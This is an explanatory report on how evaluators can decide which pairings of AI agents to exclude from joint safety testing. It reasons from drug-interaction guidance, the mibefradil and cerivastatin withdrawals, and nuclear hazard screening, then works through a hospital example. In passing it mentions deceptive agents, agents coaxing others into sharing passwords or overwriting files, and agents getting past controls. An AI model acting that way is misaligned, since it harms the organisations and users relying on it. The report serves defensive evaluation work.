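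A drug that misses the cut-off may still be harmless, so the developer can try a more detailed computer model. If that doesn't settle the question, the next step is a clinical study with a *sensitive index substrate*, a drug whose exposure rises at least fivefold when a strong inhibitor blocks the enzyme. For the enzyme CYP3A, the sedative midazolam is one such drug. If the new drug doesn't affect midazolam, the developer doesn't need to test it with the less sensitive drugs that CYP3A breaks down.

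### A worked example

Suppose a company develops a drug with a molecular weight of 400 and a C<sub>max,u</sub> of 0.02 micromolar (µM), taken as a 100 mg tablet. The cut-offs for this invented drug follow the guideline's formulas.

| Where the drug might interfere | Measured value | Has to be above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP2D6 | 5 µM | 1 µM | No clinical study |
| CYP3A in the liver | 20 µM | 1 µM | No clinical study for this site |
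| CYP3A in the gut | 20 µM | 100 µM | Model it, then test with midazolam if necessary |
| OAT3, a transporter in the kidney | 0.1 µM | 0.2 µM | Consider which other drugs the patients take |

The 1 µM cut-off is 50 × 0.02 µM. The gut has its own cut-off because a swallowed drug is much more concentrated there than in the blood. The guideline divides the dose by 250 mL, which gives 1,000 µM for this tablet, and requires an inhibition constant above a tenth of that, or 100 µM. For OAT3, a similar measure of inhibition must be more than 10 times C<sub>max,u</sub>.

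The company can therefore skip clinical studies of reversible inhibition with all drugs that CYP2D6 breaks down, even if millions of patients will take one of them with the new drug. It would still have to check whether the new drug gradually disables the enzyme, an effect that has a separate cut-off.

Suppose the company tests the drug with midazolam, and midazolam exposure rises to 1.6 times its usual level. The drug is then a weak inhibitor of CYP3A, because weak inhibitors raise exposure by a factor of 1.25 to just under 2. Moderate inhibitors raise it by a factor of at least 2, and strong ones by at least 5. Midazolam is especially sensitive to CYP3A inhibition, so exposure to other drugs that depend on CYP3A should generally rise to no more than 1.6 times its usual level. The company can then consider which of those drugs its patients are likely to take and whether such a rise would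 harm them.

### When likely co-prescription decides

The OAT3 result calls for a different kind of decision. Transporters have no index drugs, mainly because the drugs that affect one transporter tend to affect other transporters or enzymes too. A result with one drug is therefore hard to extend to others. To decide whether to run a clinical study, the company considers which OAT3-dependent drugs its patients are likely to take and how dangerous a higher exposure to them would be. Many patients with heart failure take furosemide, a diuretic that depends partly on OAT3, so a company developing a heart failure drug would have much more reason to test the combination than one developing an acne treatment for teenagers.

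The likelihood that drugs will be prescribed together plays a similar role for the enzyme CYP2B6 and for the UGT enzymes, another family that processes drugs. For UGTs, it can even determine whether the developer does the laboratory test. For the nine main transporters, the developer does the laboratory test anyway and uses this likelihood to help decide whether to do the more expensive clinical study.

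Most of the CYP decisions therefore resemble a finding of low conditional harm, because the developer expects little to happen even if patients take both drugs. The transporter decisions are closer to excluding a pair for low contact probability, meaning that patients are unlikely to take both drugs. But under FDA guidance, developers consider the other drug's safety as well as its likely use, so a rare combination can still deserve a study.

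The guideline also leaves out interactions in which two drugs' effects add up, such as when both slow the heart. A drug could pass every test in the table and still be dangerous in such a combination.

### Mibefradil's growing list

In August 1997, Roche began selling mibefradil (Posicor), a treatment for high blood pressure and chest pain, in the United States. The drug inhibited liver enzymes that help the body eliminate many other drugs. According to the FDA (1998), the label described this effect from the start but named only three drugs that could build up to dangerous levels.

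By December, the agency had received seven reports of muscle injury in patients who had taken mibefradil with simvastatin, one of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. The FDA (1997) announced new warnings against combining mibefradil with simvastatin or lovastatin. It strongly discouraged combining mibefradil with two other statins until more information was available, but expected no significant problem with fluvastatin or pravastatin, because the body breaks them down differently. The agency corrected the first version of this advice a day later because readers could have taken it to rule out every statin.

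The same announcement mentions about 20 reports of dangerously slow heart rates. More than half of these patients were also taking another drug that slows the heart, so some of the harm may have come from the kind of added effect that M12 leaves out.

Roche withdrew mibefradil on 8 June 1998. By then, the FDA knew of more than 25 drugs that could be dangerous if taken with it, too many and too varied for standard label warnings. Roche's letter to doctors, *Voluntary Market Withdrawal* (1998), gives a similar reason, that the instructions would have been too complex to implement. The drug also had no special benefit to justify the risk.

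Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR* reports that data available before Posicor's approval already showed potentially severe interactions. At a February 1997 meeting, Lemuel Moye, a member of the FDA's advisory committee, warned that patients would take the drug with others in "fairly uncontrolled situations". The cautions about combinations began on the 278th line of the label. The FDA's Janet Woodcock later said the agency had hoped for better compliance with them.

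None of these accounts gives the number of patients who took mibefradil with a drug on the list. The injury reports prove that some did, but they can't show how many others took the same combination without noticeable harm.

Patients could also be at risk without taking two drugs on the same day. *Drug causes cardiogenic shock* (Macready, 1998) describes four patients who went into cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, after switching from mibefradil to other drugs of its type. One died. Mibefradil takes days to leave the body, so its effects can overlap with those of the next drug. A count of patients with both prescriptions on the same day could miss such cases, much as the count of co-active pull requests missed agents that worked one after the other.

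### Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil

Bayer launched the cholesterol-lowering statin cerivastatin (Baycol) in the United States in February 1998. Its main danger was rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure and death. Many of the patients who developed it were also taking gemfibrozil, which lowers other fats in the blood. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004) reconstructed what happened in *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, using published studies and company documents made public in a lawsuit.

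| Date | Advice to doctors | Signs of joint use |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Generally avoid combining statins with fibrates, the class that includes gemfibrozil | By late May, five of the six US cases involved gemfibrozil |
| May 1999 | Avoid gemfibrozil unless the benefit is likely to outweigh the risk | In March, a company document put gemfibrozil in the "overwhelming majority" of reports |
| December 1999 | Never prescribe the two together (a *contraindication*) | In October, a company email put gemfibrozil in about 60% of cases |
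| August 2001 | Stop prescribing cerivastatin | Bayer was still receiving reports of cases with gemfibrozil |

The May 1999 label stated that the potential for a clinically relevant interaction "has not been assessed". Bayer planned a study of the combination that December. Company minutes from April 2001, more than three years after the launch, describe the results.

Psaty and colleagues also describe a small trial by other researchers, published in 2002. Ten people took gemfibrozil or a placebo for three days, with a single 0.3 mg dose of cerivastatin on the third. Gemfibrozil increased their exposure to cerivastatin so much that 0.3 mg had the effect of about 1.7 mg, more than twice the highest daily dose the FDA ever approved. That is a factor of about 5.6. (The article says exposure rose "by" 559%, but its 1.7 mg figure fits a rise *to* 559%.)

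The FDA guideline now lists gemfibrozil as the strong index inhibitor for CYP2C8, one of the two enzymes that break down cerivastatin. If CYP2C8 accounted for at least 25% of a new statin's elimination, the developer would generally have to study it with a strong inhibitor of that enzyme, and gemfibrozil would be the obvious choice. The number of patients likely to take both drugs wouldn't affect whether the study was required.

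Psaty and colleagues report that only a small percentage of people on cerivastatin also took gemfibrozil, yet about half of the case reports of harm came from that group. If, for illustration, 5% of users took both drugs and accounted for half the cases, their rate of reported cases would be 19 times that of the other 95%. A developer in the 1990s who left the combination untested because few patients would take it could have missed about half of the reported harm, even with a correct estimate of how many would.

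*Bayer decides to withdraw cholesterol lowering drug* (Charatan, 2001) reports 31 US deaths from severe rhabdomyolysis among people taking cerivastatin, 12 of whom were also taking gemfibrozil. *Withdrawal of cerivastatin from the world market* (Furberg and Pitt, 2001) gives a total of 52 deaths. Even if everyone had followed the contraindication against taking the two drugs together, cerivastatin would not have been safe.

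### Is a contraindication evidence that patients won't take both?

Bayer's experience suggests that a contraindication is weak evidence that doctors will not prescribe two drugs together. CMAJ's *Cerivastatin (Baycol) and gemfibrozil* (2001) shows that Bayer and Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, were still reminding doctors of the contraindication on 25 July 2001. Two weeks later, Bayer told doctors in *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001) that it was withdrawing cerivastatin because the two drugs were still being prescribed together, despite the contraindication and the company's warning letters.

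The contraindication may still have reduced joint use. Bayer's letter gives no rate of joint use before or after December 1999, and injury reports can't be used to calculate one. If joint prescriptions had fallen from 10,000 a month to 2,000, Bayer would have kept receiving reports, because the remaining patients would still have faced the same danger. To measure the effect, someone would have to count patients with overlapping prescriptions before and after the warning.

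A warning also has to reach whoever adds the second product. In the first published case, the patient had taken gemfibrozil for six months without apparent trouble before she started cerivastatin. A doctor who sees that a patient tolerates one drug may not consider it a risk when adding another. Similarly, an employee who connects a new agent to the company calendar may never have read the manual for the agent that already uses it.

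Warnings also tend to concern products that people have a reason to combine. Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil both treated unhealthy levels of fat in the blood, so some patients had reason to take both. The contraindication came after doctors had prescribed them together, much as Amazon's legal letter came after Comet had visited its store. If a vendor warns customers not to connect its agent to a particular rival, an evaluator should probably give that pairing higher priority for testing until there is evidence that customers comply.

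Actual barriers are much better evidence than a line on a label that two drugs won't be taken together. When Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, it initially kept selling the drug in Japan because patients there used neither gemfibrozil nor the 0.8 mg dose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Tied to Deaths Is Pulled*. That decision would have needed a review as soon as anyone planned to sell gemfibrozil in Japan.

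Both withdrawals happened more than 20 years before M12, so they don't test its cut-offs.

### What carries over to AI agents

Evaluators can follow the same order, first running a simple test on every agent and then using the likelihood of contact to decide which agents need a more demanding joint test. They can also set the cut-off in advance and make the simple test harsher than normal use, as the guideline does by applying a factor of 50 and using the highest recommended dose.

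The three drugs on mibefradil's first warning list were only examples of a much larger group, the drugs broken down by the enzymes that mibefradil inhibits. An exclusion or warning that names three agents has the same weakness if the danger comes from any agent that can edit a shared configuration file. It would be more useful if it also named the file and the permission to edit it. But doctors had a description of mibefradil's mechanism from the start, and it didn't prevent the injuries, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that users will work out which of their agents are affected.

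Index drugs have no counterpart among agents so far. To choose an index inhibitor, researchers need to know what it acts on and how strongly, have clinical results for it with several different drugs, and find no studies that contradict its status. An evaluator who chose an especially deceptive agent to represent all deceptive agents would have to show that it causes at least as much trouble as the others with many different partners, including some that weren't used to choose it. The mixed town in Emergence World gives reason to doubt that this would hold, because models that behaved badly among their own copies didn't keep the same ranking when placed with other models.

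Agents may not have a single scale of strength. One agent might be the best at persuading others to share passwords, while another is the most likely to overwrite their files. In this respect agents resemble transporters more than CYP enzymes, because one agent can affect another through several channels at once. Testing an agent with a deliberately hostile partner is still worthwhile, but a good result rules out only the attacks that the partner tried, whereas a negative result with itraconazole can cover a whole class.

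Drug researchers also have better records of which products are used together. Psaty and colleagues could cite 9.8 million cerivastatin prescriptions in the United States, out of 484 million for all statins. Prescriptions don't prove that patients took the pills, but researchers can link them by patient to see which drugs were prescribed at the same time. Nobody keeps a comparable national record of which agents a company runs or which of them share a folder. The vendor may learn of problems first, but it may be slow to act on them. Bayer's internal reports pointed to an interaction with gemfibrozil within about 100 days of cerivastatin's launch, but the company took more than 18 months to add the contraindication.

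Finally, itraconazole is always the same molecule, so a study from 2015 still applies to the same substance, although its dose and formulation can change and developers should consider both under the guideline. An agent, by contrast, can keep its name while its vendor replaces the underlying model. If an evaluator used one agent to represent a class, they would have to check that it still represented the class after every change to its model, tools or permissions. Until they did, every exclusion that relied on that agent would be in doubt.

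## A worked exclusion, from evidence to review date

Teams that test AI agents have no cut-offs like the drug regulators', so they rely on their own judgement, including failure thresholds that they set for each project, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). An evaluator can still break that judgement into steps that others can check. The five steps below are this report's synthesis, and the hospital group, its agents and all the numbers about them are illustrative.

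Suppose the hospital group runs six agent products at 50 sites: a coding assistant, an invoice agent, a records agent that updates patient files, an appointment agent, a meeting assistant and a browser agent. They form 21 pairings, 15 between different products and six between copies of the same product. The group already plans to test eight, including the coding assistant with a copy of itself. Its evaluator has to decide whether to exclude the other 13, starting with the coding assistant and the invoice agent.

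### Step 1: list the channels

The evaluator lists every channel through which either agent could affect the other and marks each one blocked, unused or unknown. A channel is *blocked* if a control closes it and testers have tried and failed to get past the control. It is *unused* if it is open but no contact appears in records that would have captured one. Every other channel is *unknown*.

| Channel | Mark | Illustrative evidence |
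|---|---|---|
| Network connection between the two agents | Blocked | Neither agent's approved list includes the other, and testers could not connect them |
| Software package cache | Blocked | The invoice agent has no access, and a marker that testers left there never reached it |
| Shared document store | Unused | Both agents can write to it, but in 60 working days of logs neither opened a file the other had written |
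| Staff pasting one agent's output into the other | Unknown | No log covers it |

The unknown channel still needs a decision. The group could forbid pasting but would struggle to enforce the rule. Suppose the evaluator asks staff instead, gets vague answers, and assumes ten such contacts over the next five months.

### Step 2: bound the chance of contact

For the document store, the evaluator first defines an *opportunity* for contact as one working day at one site where both agents run. Fifty sites over 60 days give 3,000 site-days, all without contact.

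Suppose each opportunity has the same probability of contact, *p*, and is independent of the others. The probability of no contact in *n* opportunities is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%, because any higher value would make a log without contacts even less likely.

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

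For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 site-days, the bound is 0.1%, or one contact per 1,000 site-days. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to logs. If the document store's log would catch only half of all contacts, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

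As with drug injuries, voluntary reports of contact between agents can't replace a log. If 3,000 customers haven't complained, an agent vendor can't count them as 3,000 opportunities in which no contact occurred, because most of those customers weren't looking for it.

Applying the bound can eliminate most claims of absence. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. Under one criterion, the number of candidates with good evidence of absence fell from 981 to 8 when the researchers applied the bound.

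#### Clustered logs

The 3,000 site-days are not independent. A site that keeps invoices and software files in separate folders on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday, so 60 days at one site give less information than one day at each of 60 sites.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Here *m* is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated observations to 1 for identical ones. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives a rough effective number of opportunities.

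| Illustrative ρ | Design effect | Effective site-days | Upper bound on contact per site-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 759 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 6% |

In the last row, each site counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about groups of related test questions.

Suppose the evaluator sets ρ to 0.05. The evaluator can't check that value against the log, because every site has a count of zero and estimating ρ requires variation. Records of other agents that do share files could help by showing whether contact is spread evenly across sites or concentrated in a few.

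The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors doesn't help either, because its width is zero when the data contain no contacts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Step 3: compare the expected harm with a tolerance

The exclusion lasts five months, or 100 working days, which across 50 sites gives 5,000 site-days on which contact could occur. The evaluator multiplies this by the 0.4% bound to get at most about 20 contacts through the document store. Adding the ten assumed contacts through staff makes 30. This is a pessimistic limit, and the true number could be zero.

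The next input is the conditional harm, which, as Reid and colleagues warn, tests of each agent alone can miss. Suppose a person approves every payment, so the worst plausible result of a contact is a misfiled invoice that takes staff four hours to correct. Thirty contacts would take up to 120 hours to correct. If the group had set a tolerance of 200 hours per exclusion beforehand, it could leave this pairing untested. It should also agree on a limit for all exclusions combined, because 12 exclusions at 200 hours each would total 2,400 hours.

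#### A rare pairing that still needs a test

For the coding assistant and the records agent, by contrast, suppose the group has two years of logs covering 25,000 site-days without a contact. Even if the evaluator generously treats every site-day as independent and ignores changes to the agents' models, the bound is 0.012% per site-day, which allows up to 0.6 expected contacts in the next 5,000 site-days.

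However, a single contact could do a lot of harm. The coding assistant might change the format of a database field, and the records agent would then write wrong values into patient files. If 5,000 staff had to work on paper for an eight-hour day, the harm would be 40,000 hours. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 24,000 hours, which is 120 times the tolerance.

Longer logs won't solve this, because getting below 200 hours would take three million site-days without contact, or 240 years for the 50 sites at 250 working days a year. In general, if *n* opportunities pass without contact, the upper limit on the expected number of contacts in the next *N* is 3*N*/*n*. An evaluator who watches for only as long as the exclusion will last therefore can't get the limit below three.

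The group should test this pairing or block the channel between the two agents. A test might show that the records agent rejects wrongly formatted values, but that finding would justify excluding the pairing from later rounds only if it brought the conditional harm below about 330 hours. If the other 11 candidates pass, the group will have nine pairings to test and 12 exclusions.

### How nuclear analysts screen out hazards

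Nuclear safety analysts also combine frequency and consequence to decide which outside events to *screen out*, because they can't model every event that might damage a reactor. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) surveys the rules that different countries use.

Under the US standard, an analyst can screen out a hazard by showing, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for a hazard that occurs less than once in 100,000 years. The analyst can screen it out if it would damage the core less than 10% of the time when it occurred. Multiplying the two limits gives the same limit of once in a million years.

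The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010) applies this reasoning to aircraft, using only distances and flight counts. A plant between five and ten miles from an airport passes the airport test if the airport has fewer than 500 × *D*<sup>2</sup> flights a year, where *D* is the distance in miles. At eight miles, the limit is 32,000. If the plant is also far enough from airways and military routes, reviewers accept that the annual probability of a crash with a serious radioactive release is below about one in ten million. The commission found that airports near the Clinton site in Illinois had too few flights to require a detailed study.

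A plant too close to an airway needs a calculation of the probability that an aircraft will crash into it. The Commission multiplies the crash rate per mile flown by the number of flights a year and the plant's effective area, then divides by the width of the airway. For commercial aircraft, it has used a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile. With illustrative values of 30,000 flights a year, an effective area of 0.05 square miles and an airway ten miles wide, the probability is about 6 in 100 million a year.

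Two of the nuclear rules would transfer well to agents. Analysts must use the highest flight count expected during the plant's licence, so an evaluator should likewise count sites the hospital group plans to open. The US standard also requires analysts to confirm each exclusion by walking around the plant and its surroundings. The hospital's evaluator could similarly check the live permission settings instead of trusting a diagram.

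The thresholds themselves don't transfer. Aircraft analysts have decades of crash records, while evaluators may have a few months of logs from agents that keep changing. Nuclear thresholds also differ widely. Switzerland's cut-off for core damage is once in a billion years, a thousand times stricter than the US figure.

Nuclear analysts disagree about whether to measure a hazard against a fixed limit or against the plant's other risks. US guidance tightens the limit for safer plants, to about once in 100 million years for some new designs. Fiely and colleagues roughly estimated that damaging meteorite strikes occur about 6 times in 100 million years, which would pass the older limit but fail the tighter one. They argue that the extra analysis brings no measurable safety benefit, but they work for Westinghouse, which sells such a plant. An evaluator who ties the tolerance to an agent's remaining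 risk would likewise have to test ever rarer pairings as the agents became safer. A fixed tolerance avoids this, but the excluded pairings may then make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

### Step 4: set a review date

The calculation in step 3 assumes that the agents' channels stay as they are. To decide how long to rely on it, suppose that new channels between two agents appear at a constant rate of *r* per month. The probability that none has appeared after *t* months is then

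exp(−*rt*)

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals. In each interval of length *d*, the chance of no new channel is about 1 − *rd*, and multiplying these chances together gives the exponential.

Suppose the group's change records cover 12 pairings for 12 months and show three new channels. That is a rate of about 0.02 per pairing-month (3/144). The probability that the exclusion still holds falls to 90% after −ln(0.9)/0.02 ≈ 5.3 months, so a review after five months seems reasonable. To keep the probability at 99% or above, the group would have to review after about two weeks. A new channel doesn't always lead to contact, so these dates are somewhat cautious.

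Even if the records listed no new channels, the evaluator couldn't set *r* to zero. Two years without a new channel in a single pairing would give an upper bound on *r* of 3/24, or 0.125 a month. At that rate, the probability that no new channel has appeared falls to 90% in less than a month.

#### When many channels open at once

A constant rate is doubtful because one launch can connect many agents on the same day, as Moltbook did. Coding agents are another example. On 4 February, GitHub (2026) announced that some paying customers could assign work to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex on its platform. In a 26 February post about extending access to more customers, GitHub (2026) described Claude, Codex and Copilot as sharing context and memory. A repository owner who turned on all three could therefore open channels between three pairs of products at once.

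Launches like this matter most to an evaluator with several exclusions. If each of the hospital's 12 exclusions fails independently at a rate of 0.02 a month, the chance that all 12 still hold after 5.3 months is only 28% (0.9<sup>12</sup>), and the evaluator should expect about one failure. Now suppose instead that every new channel comes from a launch that connects all the agents, and that such launches happen at a rate of 0.02 a month. Each exclusion still has a 90% chance of holding, but there is now a 90% chance that all 12 hold and a 10% chance that none do. If they all fail, the group could rely on them for months before finding out.

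The rate may also rise as more organisations adopt agents, so the evaluator needs review triggers as well as a date. For the coding assistant and the invoice agent, the group should reopen the exclusion if:

- either agent gains a tool, a connector or permission to write somewhere new
- an administrator or vendor adds a service, such as a shared memory, that both agents can use
- either vendor changes the underlying model
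- the agents run at more sites or on more days than the forecast allowed
- the document store's logs stop, or their format changes so that they no longer show which agent opened a file
- staff find any contact through a channel marked blocked, or an incident elsewhere shows agents getting past a similar control
- finance staff stop approving every payment, which would raise the conditional harm

A model change warrants a review even if it affects only one of the agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the same planned model upgrade helped one coding agent more than twice as much as it helped the others, so an evaluator can't infer the upgrade's effect on one agent from its effect on another.

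Administrators can report most of these events, but the group may need contracts that oblige vendors to announce model changes.

### Step 5: check a sample of the exclusions

The evaluator then draws three of the 12 exclusions at random to check. Testers check the contact estimate by planting markers and searching new logs for signs of contact. They also force the two agents in each pairing to interact, which tests the estimate of how much harm contact would cause.

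Lawyers use a similar check when a company must hand over relevant documents. In *elusion testing*, as the law firm Sidley explains, the company reviews a random sample of the documents that its search missed or its reviewers rejected. A court ordered Deal Genius to do this in a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, according to a ruling published by FindLaw.

ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the rejected documents can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have classified, including those they marked as relevant. The hospital's evaluator can likewise run the contact check on a few pairings known to interact. If the check misses those contacts, a clean result for an excluded pairing is weak evidence that its agents don't interact.

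A sample of three is also small. If one of the 12 exclusions is wrong, the sample will miss it 75% of the time. If three are wrong, it will miss all of them 38% of the time, and if six are wrong, 9%. The check is therefore likely to catch widespread errors but miss a single bad exclusion. If the group drew three different pairings at each review, every five months, it would cover all 12 in four reviews.

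If an exclusion fails the check, the evaluator should find out why before testing anything else. For example, if a document-store log missed one contact, it may have missed others, so the evaluator would need to review every exclusion that relies on that log.

### The written record

The record should contain enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation and know when to stop relying on it.

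| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Expected contacts between the coding assistant and the invoice agent are at most about 30 in five months, and expected harm is at most 120 staff hours, against a tolerance of 200 |
| Reason | Contact is rare and its harm is modest; cost and lack of access played no part |
| Scope | Current versions, models and permissions of both agents; 50 sites; up to 5,000 site-days |
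| Evidence and its date | Document-store logs from 6 July to 25 September 2026; tests of the blocked channels on 28 September; staff answers about pasting on 29 September |
| Assumptions | ρ of 0.05; ten contacts through staff; four hours of harm per contact; 0.02 new channels a month |
| Owner | The group's head of IT, who can order a test or disconnect either agent |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, five months after approval on 1 October 2026 |
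| Triggers | The seven events listed in step 4, each with the person who has to report it |

The reason needs its own field because the group may skip other tests for proportionality, regardless of whether the agents are likely to interact. The evidence dates matter as much as the approval date because if the group renewed the exclusion in March using the same logs, the record would look new but the evidence would be more than five months old.

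### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A sceptic could object that the 120 hours come from one measurement and several guesses. The total would exceed 200 hours, and the exclusion would fail, if ρ were above about 0.12 instead of 0.05, or if each contact caused seven hours of harm instead of four. Smaller errors could also combine to make it fail. Raising ρ to 0.08 gives about 154 hours, and raising the harm to six hours gives about 180, so the exclusion holds with either change alone. With both changes, the total is about 230 hours and the exclusion fails.

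Nuclear analysts have far more experience with such numbers and still have this problem. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that screening rules almost never dealt with uncertainty. Many didn't specify whether a threshold applied to a mean, a median or an upper bound, or explain why it was chosen. An estimate and its upper bound can differ greatly. To estimate the frequency of solar flares stronger than any on record, Fiely and colleagues divided 0.5 by 400 years of observations without one. The 3/*n* bound from the same observations is six times as high. The Agency also notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident resulted from a combination of outside hazards that far exceeded what the plant's owner and the regulator had expected.

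An evaluator who writes only "unlikely to interact" still relies on the same guesses, but doesn't show them. If the record gives ρ as 0.05, an administrator who knows that most sites copied their folder layout from one template can object that this is too low. The evaluator can make such objections easier by recording the values at which the exclusion would fail and setting the tolerance before doing the calculation.

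This reply doesn't cover channels missing from the list in step 1, since no later step includes an estimate for them. It also fails if the evaluator has no basis for even a rough range, such as when nobody can say whether a contact would mean losing four hours or 4,000. In that case, the group should test the pairing or block the channel.
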